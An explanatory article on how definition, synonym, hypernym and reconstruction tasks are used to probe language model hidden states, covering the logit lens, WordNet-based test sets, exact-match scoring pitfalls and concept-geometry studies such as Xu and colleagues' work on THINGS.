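# Inverse dictionary, synonym, hypernym and sequence-reconstruction tasks as probes of language model representations

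## What hidden states are and how a task can test them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. It does this in many rounds of arithmetic, each of which produces a list of numbers for every piece of the text. These lists are the model's hidden states. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what they contain, and each one is hundreds or thousands of decimals without labels.

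Researchers often use probe tasks, which are small tasks with known answers, to find out what information hidden states contain. A model, or a second program with access to the model's hidden states, has to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym, give a more general term, or recover the exact input text. The known answers make a score easy to compute. What the score reveals about the hidden states is harder to determine, and depends largely on how the researcher connects the task to them.

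### One prompt on its way through a transformer

The prompt "a domesticated animal that barks is called a" should continue with "dog". The models in this literature are mostly decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that correspond roughly to words. It splits rarer words into pieces. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey by Chang and Bergen (2023), gives the example of "preposterous", which becomes "prepo", "ster" and "ous". Typical vocabularies contain 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, according to the survey. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because anyone can download its weights, has 50,257. "Domesticated" might be one token in one model and three in another. We will assume here that every word is one token, so the text has eight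 tokens.

Each token then gets a vector, its embedding, from a table that the model learned in training. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. The two occurrences of "a" get the same embedding, so their vectors differ only after information about position is added. The eight vectors then pass through a stack of layers. This model has 48 layers, and most models have roughly 10 to 100.

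A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If h(i, l) stands for the hidden state of token i after layer l, then

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + feedforward(i, l)

and so the hidden state at any depth is the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that depth have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The paper reports hints that some components do exactly that, by adding the negative of what they find. So there is some reason to expect traces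 of the word "barks" in late layers at its own position, but no guarantee.

Attention uses several heads in parallel. For position i, each head computes a weight for every position j ≤ i, multiplies the hidden state at each j by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum. It then multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. The heads at the final "a" can therefore use information from the stream at "animal" and "barks". Because attention excludes later positions, the hidden state at "animal" is the same whether the text continues "that barks" or "that purrs", so a researcher looking for "dog" has to search at "barks" or later.

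After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final "a" by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. (Elhage and most others call W the unembedding.) The product contains a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the model answers "dog" whenever "dog" has the highest logit.

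A 48-layer model produces 384 hidden states, or about 614,000 numbers, for an eight-token prompt, and its answer is a single token at the end.

### The four tasks and WordNet

In the inverse dictionary task, the answer is the word that fits a definition, such as "dog" for the prompt above. In the synonym task, it is a word with nearly the same meaning as a given word, such as "joyful" for "happy". In the hypernym task, it is a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". Sequence reconstruction means recovering the input tokens in order from the model's output or its hidden states. In the running example, these are all eight tokens from the first "a" to the last.

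Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, chose the inverse dictionary, synonym and hypernym tasks because the answer depends strictly on the input tokens and how they combine, while the output stays as short as possible. "A tame animal that barks is called a" should lead to "dog", as should the same prompt with "domesticated" in place of "tame". A hidden state could therefore lose the difference between the two words and still support the inverse dictionary task, but it would not support reconstruction. A state could also preserve every token without representing the concept of a dog.

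The known answers for the word tasks usually come from WordNet, an English lexical database that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in 1985. It groups words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms that stand for one meaning, usually with a short definition. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counts two words as synonymous if they share at least one sense, and Princeton University describes the members of a synset as interchangeable in some context. Both definitions are weaker than sameness of meaning. "Leaf" belongs to one synset with "foliage", another with "folio", and a third for the hinged flap of a table, so a request for a synonym of "leaf" that doesn't specify the sense has unrelated answers. By Miller's count, about 17% of the words in the database had more than one sense, and only about 40% had any synonym.

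Synonymy is symmetric, so if "sad" is a synonym of "unhappy", then "unhappy" is a synonym of "sad". Hypernymy is asymmetric and transitive. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so "plant" is a hypernym of "sugar maple", though a distant one.

In Open English Wordnet (2024), a successor to WordNet that volunteers maintain, the synset for "dog" also contains "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". Its definition mentions domestication since prehistoric times, while barking appears only in the example sentence. Miller remarks that a noun usually has just one direct hypernym, but WordNet's entry for "dog" gives two, "canine" and "domestic animal". "Animal" is seven steps up the canine branch, after "carnivore", "mammal", "vertebrate" and others. All these hypernyms are correct, so a score depends on which of them the test accepts.

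Princeton no longer develops the original WordNet database. The latest release of Open English Wordnet, dated 31 December 2025, moves proper names into a separate resource, so test sets built from different editions will not match exactly.

### Ways of joining a task to the hidden states

In the simplest procedure, the researcher gives the model a prompt and scores its answer without reading or changing the hidden states. A correct answer, such as "dog", shows that the computation from tokens to output carried the necessary information, but not at which layer or in what form. A wrong answer is hard to interpret. The model may lack the word, the prompt's wording may have misled it (Chang and Bergen stress how much small changes in phrasing matter), or it may have answered "hound", which the test did not list as correct.

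Scoring outputs works with any model a user can query. Everything else on the list requires access to the hidden states, so researchers outside the large companies use models with downloadable weights. For instance, Aljaafari and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2019 to 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. It is an open question whether findings on such models hold for the much larger ones of 2026.

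A trained probe is a small classifier or regressor that takes the hidden state from one layer and predicts a property of the text. The researcher freezes the model, collects the states for several thousand prompts, and labels each prompt, for example by whether the word being defined is an animal. The researcher then fits the probe on most of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Success on the held-out prompts means that a probe of that kind can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from that layer. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, as the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, notes in its course material. The lab adds that a probe can find only what the researcher thought to label. If the probe fails, the property may be missing, or present in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

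The logit lens needs no training. It comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who goes by nostalgebraist. A model applies its output matrix only after the last layer, but the hidden states in the middle have the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the matrix there:

lens(i, l) = softmax(W · norm(h(i, l)))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the output matrix. The formula gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer, and at layer 20 it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In the running example, one would apply the formula at the final "a" in each layer and record the layer where "dog" first ranks highest, or its rank among the 50,257 tokens in the layers before that.

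On GPT-2, the lens gave nonsense at some very early layers and words of the right general type at later ones, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer was often already near the top. Nostalgebraist suggests that this works because each layer adds to a running sum and training favours many small changes over a few large ones, which together tend to keep the vectors in one common coordinate system. Nostalgebraist also points out that the lens could fail on a model that rotated all its vectors at every layer. Such a model could lose no information and make identical predictions, but the lens would show gibberish.

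When "dog" appears at the top in layer 30, then, the layer holds the answer in the form the output matrix uses, which is more than a trained probe can establish. The word's absence would prove little, as one of the post's examples shows. The text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the lens shows the word only in the last few layers. The model must have had the information earlier in some other form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens works even less well on two other families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the plain lens showed nothing readable before layer 21, but a version with a small trained correction for each layer gave readable results there. The lens is also poorly suited to sequence reconstruction, because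 it expresses a state as a guess about the next token. Nostalgebraist found that the states after the first layer almost never look like the input token, though that token often keeps a rank in the hundreds or thousands, well above chance.

One can also compare hidden states with each other directly, without using the model's predictions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "happy" is closer to "joyful" than to "wooden", the layer's geometry reflects something that synonyms share, which might be meaning or might only be that they appear in similar contexts. "Unhappy" is a better comparison than "wooden" because it appears in many of the same contexts as "happy" but differs in meaning. A null result is weak evidence that the layer doesn't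 encode the relation, since the relation may occupy only a few directions in a 1,600-dimensional space and the others can obscure it. Elhage and colleagues note that a single attention head often works in a space of only 64 or 128 dimensions. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself test hypernymy by showing whether "dog" or "animal" is more general.

The methods above only observe hidden states. A researcher can also change a hidden state partway through the model, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the answer changes. For example, one might replace the state at "barks" with the state from a prompt about purring or, as Aljaafari and colleagues do, merge the states of several tokens into one vector. If the answer changes from "dog" to "cat", the later layers depended on the state at that position and depth. This is causal evidence, which observation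 alone cannot provide. If the answer becomes nonsense, the change may have destroyed something necessary or produced a vector unlike any that occurred in training. If the answer is still "dog", the later layers no longer needed that state. This does not mean the state was empty, because attention may already have copied its content to the final "a".

Another way to reconstruct a sequence is to search for the input that reproduces its recorded hidden states. The researcher runs candidate tokens through the same model and keeps the one whose state matches. Since later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, the search can go from left to right, one token at a time. An exact match that no other candidate achieves shows that the states determine the text, but not that the model or a fast decoding method could recover the text without such a search. A failed search may mean that two inputs share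 a state, in which case the map from inputs to states is not injective (one-to-one), or only that the search stopped too early.

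## How the word tasks are built and scored

A score on a word task depends on the prompt, which items the researcher includes, and which answers count as correct. Aljaafari and colleagues describe these choices in the appendices to their 2026 paper.

In their inverse dictionary task, the model reads a definition D and its answer is

T = argmax P(t | D), over all t in V

where V is the vocabulary and P(t | D) is the probability of t as the next token. "Argmax" picks out the t with the highest probability, so this is greedy decoding for a single token. The synonym and hypernym tasks use the same formula with a word W in place of D. Only the prompts differ:

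- inverse dictionary: "[definition] is called a"
- synonym: "[word] is a synonym of"
- hypernym: "[word] is a type of"

An answer is correct only if it is identical to the one in the dataset. The search seems to cover every token, although the appendix describes V as a set of possible terms. Sample outputs from altered models include an HTML tag and fragments such as "di". GPT-2 therefore has 50,257 possible answers, and a random guess would almost never be right.

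The sample items differ a little from these templates. The inverse dictionary prompts end in a colon and a quotation mark, and the other two put the given word in quotation marks. This can affect scores because a natural next token after `"journal" is a synonym of` is another quotation mark, which counts as wrong even if the model would have put "diary" after it.

The prompts also contain no solved examples. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) instead starts its prompts with a few pairs in the form "[Description] ⇒ [Word]", then gives the description to name. The pairs show that a single word should follow, and the arrow works for any part of speech.

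### From WordNet to test items

Aljaafari and colleagues extracted the definitions, synonyms and hypernyms for each of WordNet's more than 117,000 synsets and removed punctuation, special characters and some of the text in parentheses. They used 20% of the data for fine-tuning (further training on the task itself), 8% for validation and 72% for testing.

They then dropped every test item whose answer was longer than one token in the vocabulary of the model under test. This keeps scoring simple, because the model has to produce only one token, which has a single probability. The filter applies only to the answer. A hypernym prompt can contain "guama", the name of a tropical tree, however many tokens it takes up, because the answer is "tree".

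Since tokenisers split words differently, each model family has its own test set:

| Model family | Inverse dictionary | Synonym | Hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11,948 | 7,753 | 25,364 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14,927 | 9,195 | 31,845 |
| Llama 3 | 14,991 | 9,360 | 31,962 |
| Gemma | 24,831 | 16,014 | 44,687 |

Gemma's vocabulary is larger than GPT-2's and contains many whole words that GPT-2 splits, so its inverse dictionary set is more than twice as large. The additional words are probably rarer, and rare words are probably harder to name from a definition, so accuracies aren't strictly comparable across families. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have sets of almost the same size, but the items may differ. Comparisons within a family are sound because its members share a tokeniser. To compare families fairly, one could keep only the items whose answer is a single token in all four vocabularies.

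The paper reports smaller test sets for the fine-tuned models than for the original models, such as 8,651 inverse dictionary items for GPT-2. For every family and task, the smaller set is about 72% of the larger one, which matches the test portion's share of the data. Apparently the original models were tested on the entire filtered dataset and the fine-tuned models only on the test portion. The scores before and after fine-tuning therefore don't come from identical items, though the two sets should be about equally difficult if the split was random.

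### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

The models in this experiment date from 2019 to 2024. *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same accuracies and includes one more model, GPT-2 medium. All figures are percentages, and "FT" marks the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Inverse dictionary | Synonym | Hypernym | Inverse dictionary, FT | Synonym, FT | Hypernym, FT |
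|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.10 | 2.59 | 17.04 | 13.52 | 8.18 | 26.59 |
| GPT-2 medium | 10.70 | 4.27 | 16.77 | 16.34 | 11.65 | 28.75 |
| GPT-2 large | 11.33 | 5.93 | 13.90 | 17.80 | 11.78 | 27.66 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.21 | 6.10 | 12.03 | 18.83 | 10.94 | 28.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.35 | 7.61 | 14.64 | 30.01 | 13.70 | 31.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.35 | 7.53 | 14.40 | 31.80 | 13.66 | 31.95 |
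| Gemma-2B | 16.76 | 6.38 | 10.16 | 9.57 | 10.75 | 23.31 |
| Llama3-3B | 20.51 | 8.26 | 12.19 | 26.42 | 13.43 | 31.10 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.17 | 10.80 | 15.30 | 18.28 | 10.75 | 24.14 |

Before fine-tuning, inverse dictionary accuracy rises with model size in every family, but hypernym accuracy doesn't. GPT-2 small has the highest hypernym score, 17.04%, compared with 15.30% for Llama3-8B, which has about 60 times as many parameters. The different test sets might explain some of this, but they can't explain why hypernym accuracy also falls with size among the GPT-2 models, which were tested on the same items.

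It seems unlikely that GPT-2 large has less information about categories than GPT-2 small. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 small has the lowest hypernym score of the three, which suggests that the larger models already had the information but continued the prompt in some other way. The paper doesn't explain the result. It may be that many WordNet items share a broad answer such as "tree", and that a weaker model gives such answers more often and is sometimes right.

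Fine-tuning raised most scores but lowered some. Aljaafari and colleagues used the same settings for every model, with three passes through the training data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. On the inverse dictionary task, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 13.35% to 31.80%, but Gemma-2B fell from 16.76% to 9.57% and Llama3-8B from 25.17% to 18.28%. The smaller Llama3-3B improved and ended up ahead of Llama3-8B on all three tasks. They note the exception but don't give a cause. My best guess is that the shared settings suited some models badly. Whatever the cause, these scores depend partly on how well the fine-tuning went.

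### What exact match counts as wrong

The WordNet entry for "dog" shows how exact match works in practice. The inverse dictionary item, whose definition starts with "a member of the genus Canis", works well because "dog" is the only one of the animal's three names short enough to pass the filter. There is no synonym item with "dog" as the prompt, because the other two names, "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris", have two words each and can't be single tokens. The reverse item, with "Canis familiaris" in the prompt and "dog" as the answer, can stay.

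The filter removes "domestic animal" and "domesticated animal" from the direct hypernyms of "dog", which leaves at most "canine" and "canid". A model that answers "animal" is correct but probably gets no credit. The sample items pair "hexagon" with "polygon" and "hotel" with "building", which look like immediate hypernyms, although the appendix illustrates the task with "cat" and "animal". Other senses of "dog" add further answers. The entry for the English noun in ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words, also lists "chap", since "dog" can refer to a man.

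Several correct answers to one prompt can also limit accuracy. If a synset has four single-token members and the dataset includes every ordered pair, there are 12 items but only four different prompts. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, so it can get at most four of the 12 items right, or 33%. For a synset with n such members, the ceiling is 1/(n − 1). Aljaafari and colleagues don't specify whether they kept every pair or one synonym per word. If they kept one, there is no such ceiling, but a valid synonym is marked wrong unless it is the one in the dataset.

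The inverse dictionary prompt ends with "is called a", which calls for a noun, but the dataset includes verbs and adjectives. One sample item is "make an effort or attempt is called a", with the answer "try", and others have the answers "cook", "miss" and "plain". All four words can also be nouns, which may have helped the models get them right. But a verb such as "persuade" would be a very unlikely continuation, even for a model that links it perfectly to its definition. The "a" also makes words that begin with a vowel sound, such as "owl", less likely, because they need "an".

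Exact match therefore gives a lower bound on how often a model produces a valid answer. Finding the true rate would require checking the rejected answers.

### Keeping only the items a model got right

When Aljaafari and colleagues merge hidden states, they test each model only on the items it answered correctly beforehand, so any wrong answer afterwards must result from the merging. Baseline accuracy is so low that only about 200 of the 7,753 synonym items (2.59%) remain for GPT-2 small, and about 1,010 for Llama3-8B. In a sample of 200, each item changes accuracy by half a percentage point, and an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points.

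The two models are also tested on different items, because each is tested only on those it answered correctly. GPT-2 small's 200 items are probably among the easiest, and Llama3-8B's larger set probably contains harder ones. If merging hurts Llama3-8B more, its harder items may be part of the reason. Testing both models on the items that both answered correctly would remove this difference.

The selection also means that every model starts at 100%, so its score can only fall. An item stays in the set even if "diary" was only slightly more probable than the runner-up, and almost any disturbance could reverse that order. An item where "diary" came a close second is excluded, so a change from wrong to right is never counted. Any intervention can therefore be expected to lower the score somewhat, and the useful comparison is with a different disturbance of similar strength.

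Exact match scoring doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to the correct one. In one sample, merging changes the answer for "voice" from "sound" to "noise", and in another it changes the answer for "guama" from "tree" to "street". Each change counts as one lost item, although "noise" is a much better answer than "street".

### Other ways to score an answer

Some researchers keep a single target but choose items for which it is nearly the only reasonable answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) uses concrete nouns with highly informative descriptions and compares the model's completion with the name of the object each description was written for. The paper describes this as a favourable case. Choosing such items avoids much of the ambiguity, but the results don't extend to verbs or abstract words.

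Another option is to accept a set of answers. For synonyms, the set could be every other member of every synset that contains the given word. For hypernyms, it could be the terms further up the hierarchy, with either a limit on the number of steps or less credit for more distant terms. Without one of these restrictions, a model could get every noun right by always answering "entity", the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy.

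One can also record the rank of the target:

rank(T) = 1 + the number of tokens t with P(t | D) > P(T | D)

Exact match is the share of items with rank 1. It gives an item zero whether the target "dog" comes second to "wolf" or 30,000th, while the rank shows the difference. A valid alternative ranked above the target still lowers the target's position, but only by one place. With ranks, researchers could also test an intervention on all 7,753 synonym items instead of 200, since a target can move up or down from any position. However, they need the model's probabilities to compute ranks, not just its answer.

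The remaining approach compares vectors instead of words. Mickus, van Deemter and colleagues (2022), in *Semeval-2022 Task 1*, describe CODWOE, a competition that tested whether dictionary definitions and word embeddings carry the same information. In its reverse dictionary track, a system read a definition and had to produce the defined word's embedding, a vector of 256 numbers. Li, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *LingJing at SemEval-2022 Task 1*, give the example of a definition of "breakfast" and its three target vectors. One came from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the contexts it appears in. Another came from ELECTRA, a transformer. The third, included for comparison, encoded only the word's spelling.

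The data covered five languages, with 43,608 training definitions and 6,208 test definitions in each. The organisers prohibited pretrained models because these would have brought in outside information. CODWOE therefore doesn't test what a large language model's hidden states contain, but a researcher could train a probe to predict a word's embedding from the hidden state at the end of its definition, and score the probe in the same way.

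The competition used three measures. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the numbers in the predicted vector and those in the target. Cosine similarity compares their directions. The third measure is a ranking. If p(i) is the prediction for item i and t(i) its target, then

ranking(i) = (number of j with cos(p(i), t(j)) > cos(p(i), t(i))) / (number of test items)

The best possible value is 0, and random predictions average about 0.5.

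The measures often disagreed. For English word2vec vectors, the organisers' simple baseline had an error of 0.911, a cosine of 0.151 and a ranking of 0.490. The IRB-NLP team had a worse error, 0.964, but the best cosine, 0.260, and the best ranking, 0.231. That ranking still means that, on average, about 1,430 other targets were closer to the prediction than the correct one. Li and colleagues placed first, with an error of 0.862, a cosine of 0.243 and a ranking of 0.329.

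A high cosine can mean very little on its own. For the English spelling vectors, the baseline reached a cosine of 0.790, but its ranking was 0.502, no better than chance. This can happen when all the targets point in similar directions, because any typical vector is then close to all of them. *JSI at SemEval-2022 Task 1* (Tran, Martinc and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case for Spanish word2vec vectors, where the model beat the baseline on both error and cosine but had a ranking of 0.499. A system could get such scores by producing nearly the same average vector for every definition.

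Scoring by vector distance gives partial credit for near misses, which exact match cannot do, but it can also reward antonyms, which Tran and colleagues note are wrong answers that can lie close to the target.

CODWOE also had a track in the opposite direction, from embedding to definition. Because a word can have several correct definitions, the organisers scored each output twice, by its word overlap with the intended definition and by its best overlap with any listed definition of the same word. The second method raised the English word2vec baseline's score from 0.030 to 0.040 for the same outputs. Accepting more answers did not make word overlap a good measure of meaning. Mickus and colleagues report that one team tried nonsense definitions such as ", or ." and found that these could score among the highest in some languages under the first method.

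## Recovering a word from its definition

Writers were using reverse dictionaries before anyone used the inverse dictionary task to study language models. The website OneLook, for example, searches over a thousand dictionaries for entries that resemble a description. *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (Hill, Cho and colleagues, 2015) compared OneLook with neural networks trained to turn a definition into a vector. The target was the defined word's word2vec vector, a list of 500 numbers learned beforehand from about 8 billion words of text. Given "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", a network should produce a vector close to the one for "giraffe". The system then lists the words whose vectors are nearest to the network's output.

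The training data contained about 900,000 definitions of 100,000 words, from five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia articles. On 500 WordNet definitions of words that the networks had never seen defined, the best network put the correct word in its top ten 46% of the time. In the median case, it ranked 14 other words above the correct one. Adding up the word2vec vectors of the words in the definition, with no training, gave a median rank of 923.

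Hill and colleagues tried two designs. One processed the words of the definition in order. The other transformed each word's vector and added the results, so it gave the same output for "a dog that chases a cat" and "a cat that chases a dog". The second design did at least as well, which suggests that the words in most definitions are enough to identify the term being defined, regardless of their order.

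Hill and colleagues also asked native speakers to describe 200 common words in a sentence each, such as "when you like one thing more than another thing" for "prefer". The best networks and OneLook both ranked the target word in the top ten 38% of the time. These results show that a definition contains enough information to find the word, but not that an ordinary language model extracts it, because Hill and colleagues trained the networks specifically for this task.

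### Matching words and definitions

Senel and Schütze (2021), in *Does He Wink or Does He Nod?*, tested models trained only to predict text. They took 51,260 noun synsets and 8,487 verb synsets from WordNet and grouped each with the other synsets under the same hypernym. The group for "a cappella singing" includes "caroling", "crooning" and "bel canto". The model has to pick the right word for a definition, or the right definition for a word, from about 50 candidates on average. To determine its choice, the researchers insert a definition into a template such as "[definition] is the definition of" and compute the probability of each candidate word as the continuation.

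The largest GPT-2 model, from 2019, chose the right definition for 47.3% of nouns but the right word for only 29.8%. Random guessing would get 7.6%. Senel and Schütze suggest that definitions are easier to tell apart because they contain more information than single words. Word frequency may also contribute, because choosing a word means comparing the probabilities of different words, which favors common ones. Frequency matters much less when choosing a definition, since the comparison is between the probabilities of the same word after different definitions.

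The same model chose the right definition for 53.3% of nouns that occurred at least 100 times in a Wikipedia corpus, but for 37.7% of those that occurred fewer than 10 times. Accuracy also fell from 62.9% for general terms near the top of WordNet's hierarchy to 31.5% for the most specific ones, such as breeds of cattle, even though the specific terms had far fewer competitors.

The errors were often near misses. For "beckon", the model chose "signal by winking" over "signal with the hands or nod", which is the right general category but misses the detail that separates beckoning from other signals. Two native speakers who tried 20 small groups for each task did about as well as the best models, choosing the right definition 62.5% of the time and the right word 57.5% of the time. With so few items this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a score of 50% on this test is better than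 it looks.

### Naming objects from a few examples

Ningyu Xu and colleagues at Fudan University turned the task into a method for studying hidden states in a 2024 preprint, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, and a 2025 journal article, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. Their main model was the base version of LLaMA3-70B, which was trained only to predict the next token. This open-weight model from 2024 is much larger than those in the WordNet experiments but much less capable than the best models of 2026.

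The words come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with short descriptions. Xu and colleagues took demonstrations from 20% of the objects and tested the model on the rest. The prompts use the arrow format from the previous section, with N demonstrations such as "a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe" before a new description such as "a domesticated descendant of the wolf". The model's answer is the text it generates up to the end of the line, and it counts as correct if it matches the object's name or a synonym listed in THINGS.

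LLaMA3-70B named 79.51% of the objects with one demonstration and 89.45% with 24, averaged over five runs with different random demonstrations. Further demonstrations hardly helped.

Xu and colleagues represent a concept with the hidden state at the arrow after the new description, taken from the next-to-last layer. The preprint uses the same position but apparently the last layer. At this position, the model has processed the whole description and is about to produce the name.

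High accuracy doesn't show how the model arrives at the name. It might follow whatever pairing the prompt contains. Xu and colleagues tested this by mislabelling a demonstration. For example, when the only demonstration paired the description of a dog with the letter "K", the model completed the same description with "K". As the researchers added correct demonstrations for other objects, the model gradually switched to "dog", although the false pairing was still in the prompt. The same happened when the false label was a random string of letters or the name of another object.

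The other examples establish that the task is to name the object, and the model eventually does this instead of copying the false label from an exact match in the prompt. The smaller LLaMA3-8B made the same shift but never regained its normal accuracy, and it did worst when the false label was a letter or a random string.

Xu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a lookup table that rigidly maps descriptions to words. The result is good evidence that the model isn't looking the word up in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence against a lookup in memory, because LLaMA3-70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which probably included WordNet and many other dictionaries. A model that had memorised their entries could also start by copying "K" and switch to "dog" once the other examples made the task clear.

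Rewording the descriptions tests memorisation more directly. The researchers had GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, write new definitions of every object and checked by hand that the definitions varied. LLaMA3-70B still named 83% of the objects, so verbatim recall can't explain most of its success. They also tested models on the 200 descriptions that Hill and colleagues had collected from native speakers. LLaMA2-13B, a 2023 model, got 74% of them right, compared with 43% for an earlier system trained specifically for the task. But these descriptions had been online for years, so they may have been in its training data too.

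Even a new paraphrase usually repeats facts found in many dictionaries, so a model that has read dozens of definitions of "dog" may recognise another one without having memorised any of them. Whether this counts as inference or flexible memory depends partly on how those terms are defined. A cleaner test would use definitions of invented objects, or of words coined after the model's training ended.

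Xu and colleagues also shuffled the words in the descriptions. When they shuffled all of them, accuracy fell from 89.45% to 77.52%. So the model makes some use of word order, but it can name most objects from a scrambled list such as "wolf the a of descendant domesticated". This fits with the success of Hill and colleagues' network, which ignores word order. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model combines words according to the grammar of the sentence.

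### Why these scores are higher than the WordNet baselines

Llama3-8B, the best model in the previous section's WordNet experiments, got 25.17% of the inverse dictionary items right without fine-tuning. That is 64 points below LLaMA3-70B's best result on THINGS.

Some of the gap comes from which words were tested. THINGS contains only concrete objects that people can easily name and describe. When Xu and colleagues tested LLaMA3-70B with 24 demonstrations on 21,402 WordNet concepts, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs, its accuracy was 71.59%. They suggest that words such as "have", "make" and "take" are harder to describe precisely. This set is still easier than WordNet as a whole, because it contains only words that psychologists have rated for concreteness and for the age at which people learn them, which would exclude most obscure species names.

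Accuracy also depends on demonstrations. The preprint compared prompts that had 24 demonstrations with prompts that had none and followed the description with "can be called as". Across 15 models, accuracy was 25.2% lower on average without demonstrations, probably because nothing in the prompt showed that a single name should follow.

Model size also matters. LLaMA3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, and across the models in the 2025 article, the rank correlation between size and accuracy on THINGS was 0.915. The scoring on THINGS was also more generous, accepting synonyms and names longer than one token. Because the two sets of experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell how many points each difference contributed. But the low WordNet scores clearly don't mean that language models in general can't connect words to definitions.

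### The geometry of the concepts

Accuracy measures only a model's answers, so Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to study the vectors behind them. This method, which comes from neuroscience, compares two sets of vectors by comparing how the vectors within each set relate to one another.

The following numbers are invented similarities between the vectors of three concepts, in prompts with one demonstration and in prompts with 120.

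| Pair | One demonstration | 120 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| dog and hammer | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| wolf and hammer | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The alignment between the two sets is the rank correlation between the two columns. Dog and wolf are the most similar pair in both, but the other two pairs swap places. With n pairs, and d as the difference between a pair's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

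If the order were the same in both columns, the alignment would be 1, even if the numbers differed. All 1,854 THINGS concepts would give about 1.7 million pairs. The method never compares a vector from one set directly with a vector from the other, so it also works for two models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

In LLaMA3-70B, the arrangement of concepts after one demonstration had an alignment of 0.800 with the arrangement after 120 demonstrations. After 24 demonstrations, the alignment was 0.970, so the relations between concepts become almost independent of which examples are in the prompt. The article mainly measures the similarity of two vectors by a rank correlation of their entries, but cosine similarity gave the same pattern, rising from 0.759 to 0.962.

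Alignment also rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.976. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each data point is a number of demonstrations, so there are only a few points, and both quantities rise as demonstrations are added. Any two quantities that do this will have a rank correlation near 1. Eight points with one neighbouring pair out of order would give 0.976.

A more serious problem is that only one layer separates the vectors from the model's output, so they must already be close to a prediction of the next token. If the model is about to answer "dog" in both contexts, the two vectors will be similar for that reason alone. The stable geometry might therefore only reflect the model giving the same answers in different contexts.

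A control in *On the Tip of the Tongue* weakens this explanation. The researchers replaced the descriptions in the prompts with pairs such as "dog ⇒ dog", so the model could produce the same words by copying. They then sorted the vectors into categories such as animals and food by averaging the vectors of each category's known members and assigning each remaining concept to the nearest average. This worked for about 90% of concepts with descriptions but only roughly 60% to 85% with copying, depending on the model, although the next word was the same. The vector must therefore contain more than the identity of the next word.

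Xu and colleagues also trained probes to predict thousands of yes-or-no features from the vectors, such as whether something lives under water. The probes had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 80% on the vectors from descriptions, and they also did relatively well on the vectors from copying. Both kinds of prompt seem to preserve the features, while descriptions seem to make the category more prominent in the overall geometry. This may be because descriptions often state the category outright, as "a small very thin pancake" does.

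In the 2025 article, models that named more than 70% of the objects arranged them in similar ways, while models that named fewer than 50% arranged them differently from LLaMA3-70B and from one another. Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a rank correlation of 0.831. Xu and colleagues conclude that good language models converge on a shared conceptual structure. The convergence seems real, but it doesn't show that the structure causes the better performance. Larger models with more training data tend to have both the shared structure and better performance, so scale could produce the correlation even if the models never used the structure for reasoning.

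### Comparison with human judgments

If the vectors represent concepts in a humanlike way, their similarities should match people's judgments. SimLex-999 is a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity in meaning rather than association. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not similar. The similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors had a rank correlation of 0.776 with the human ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

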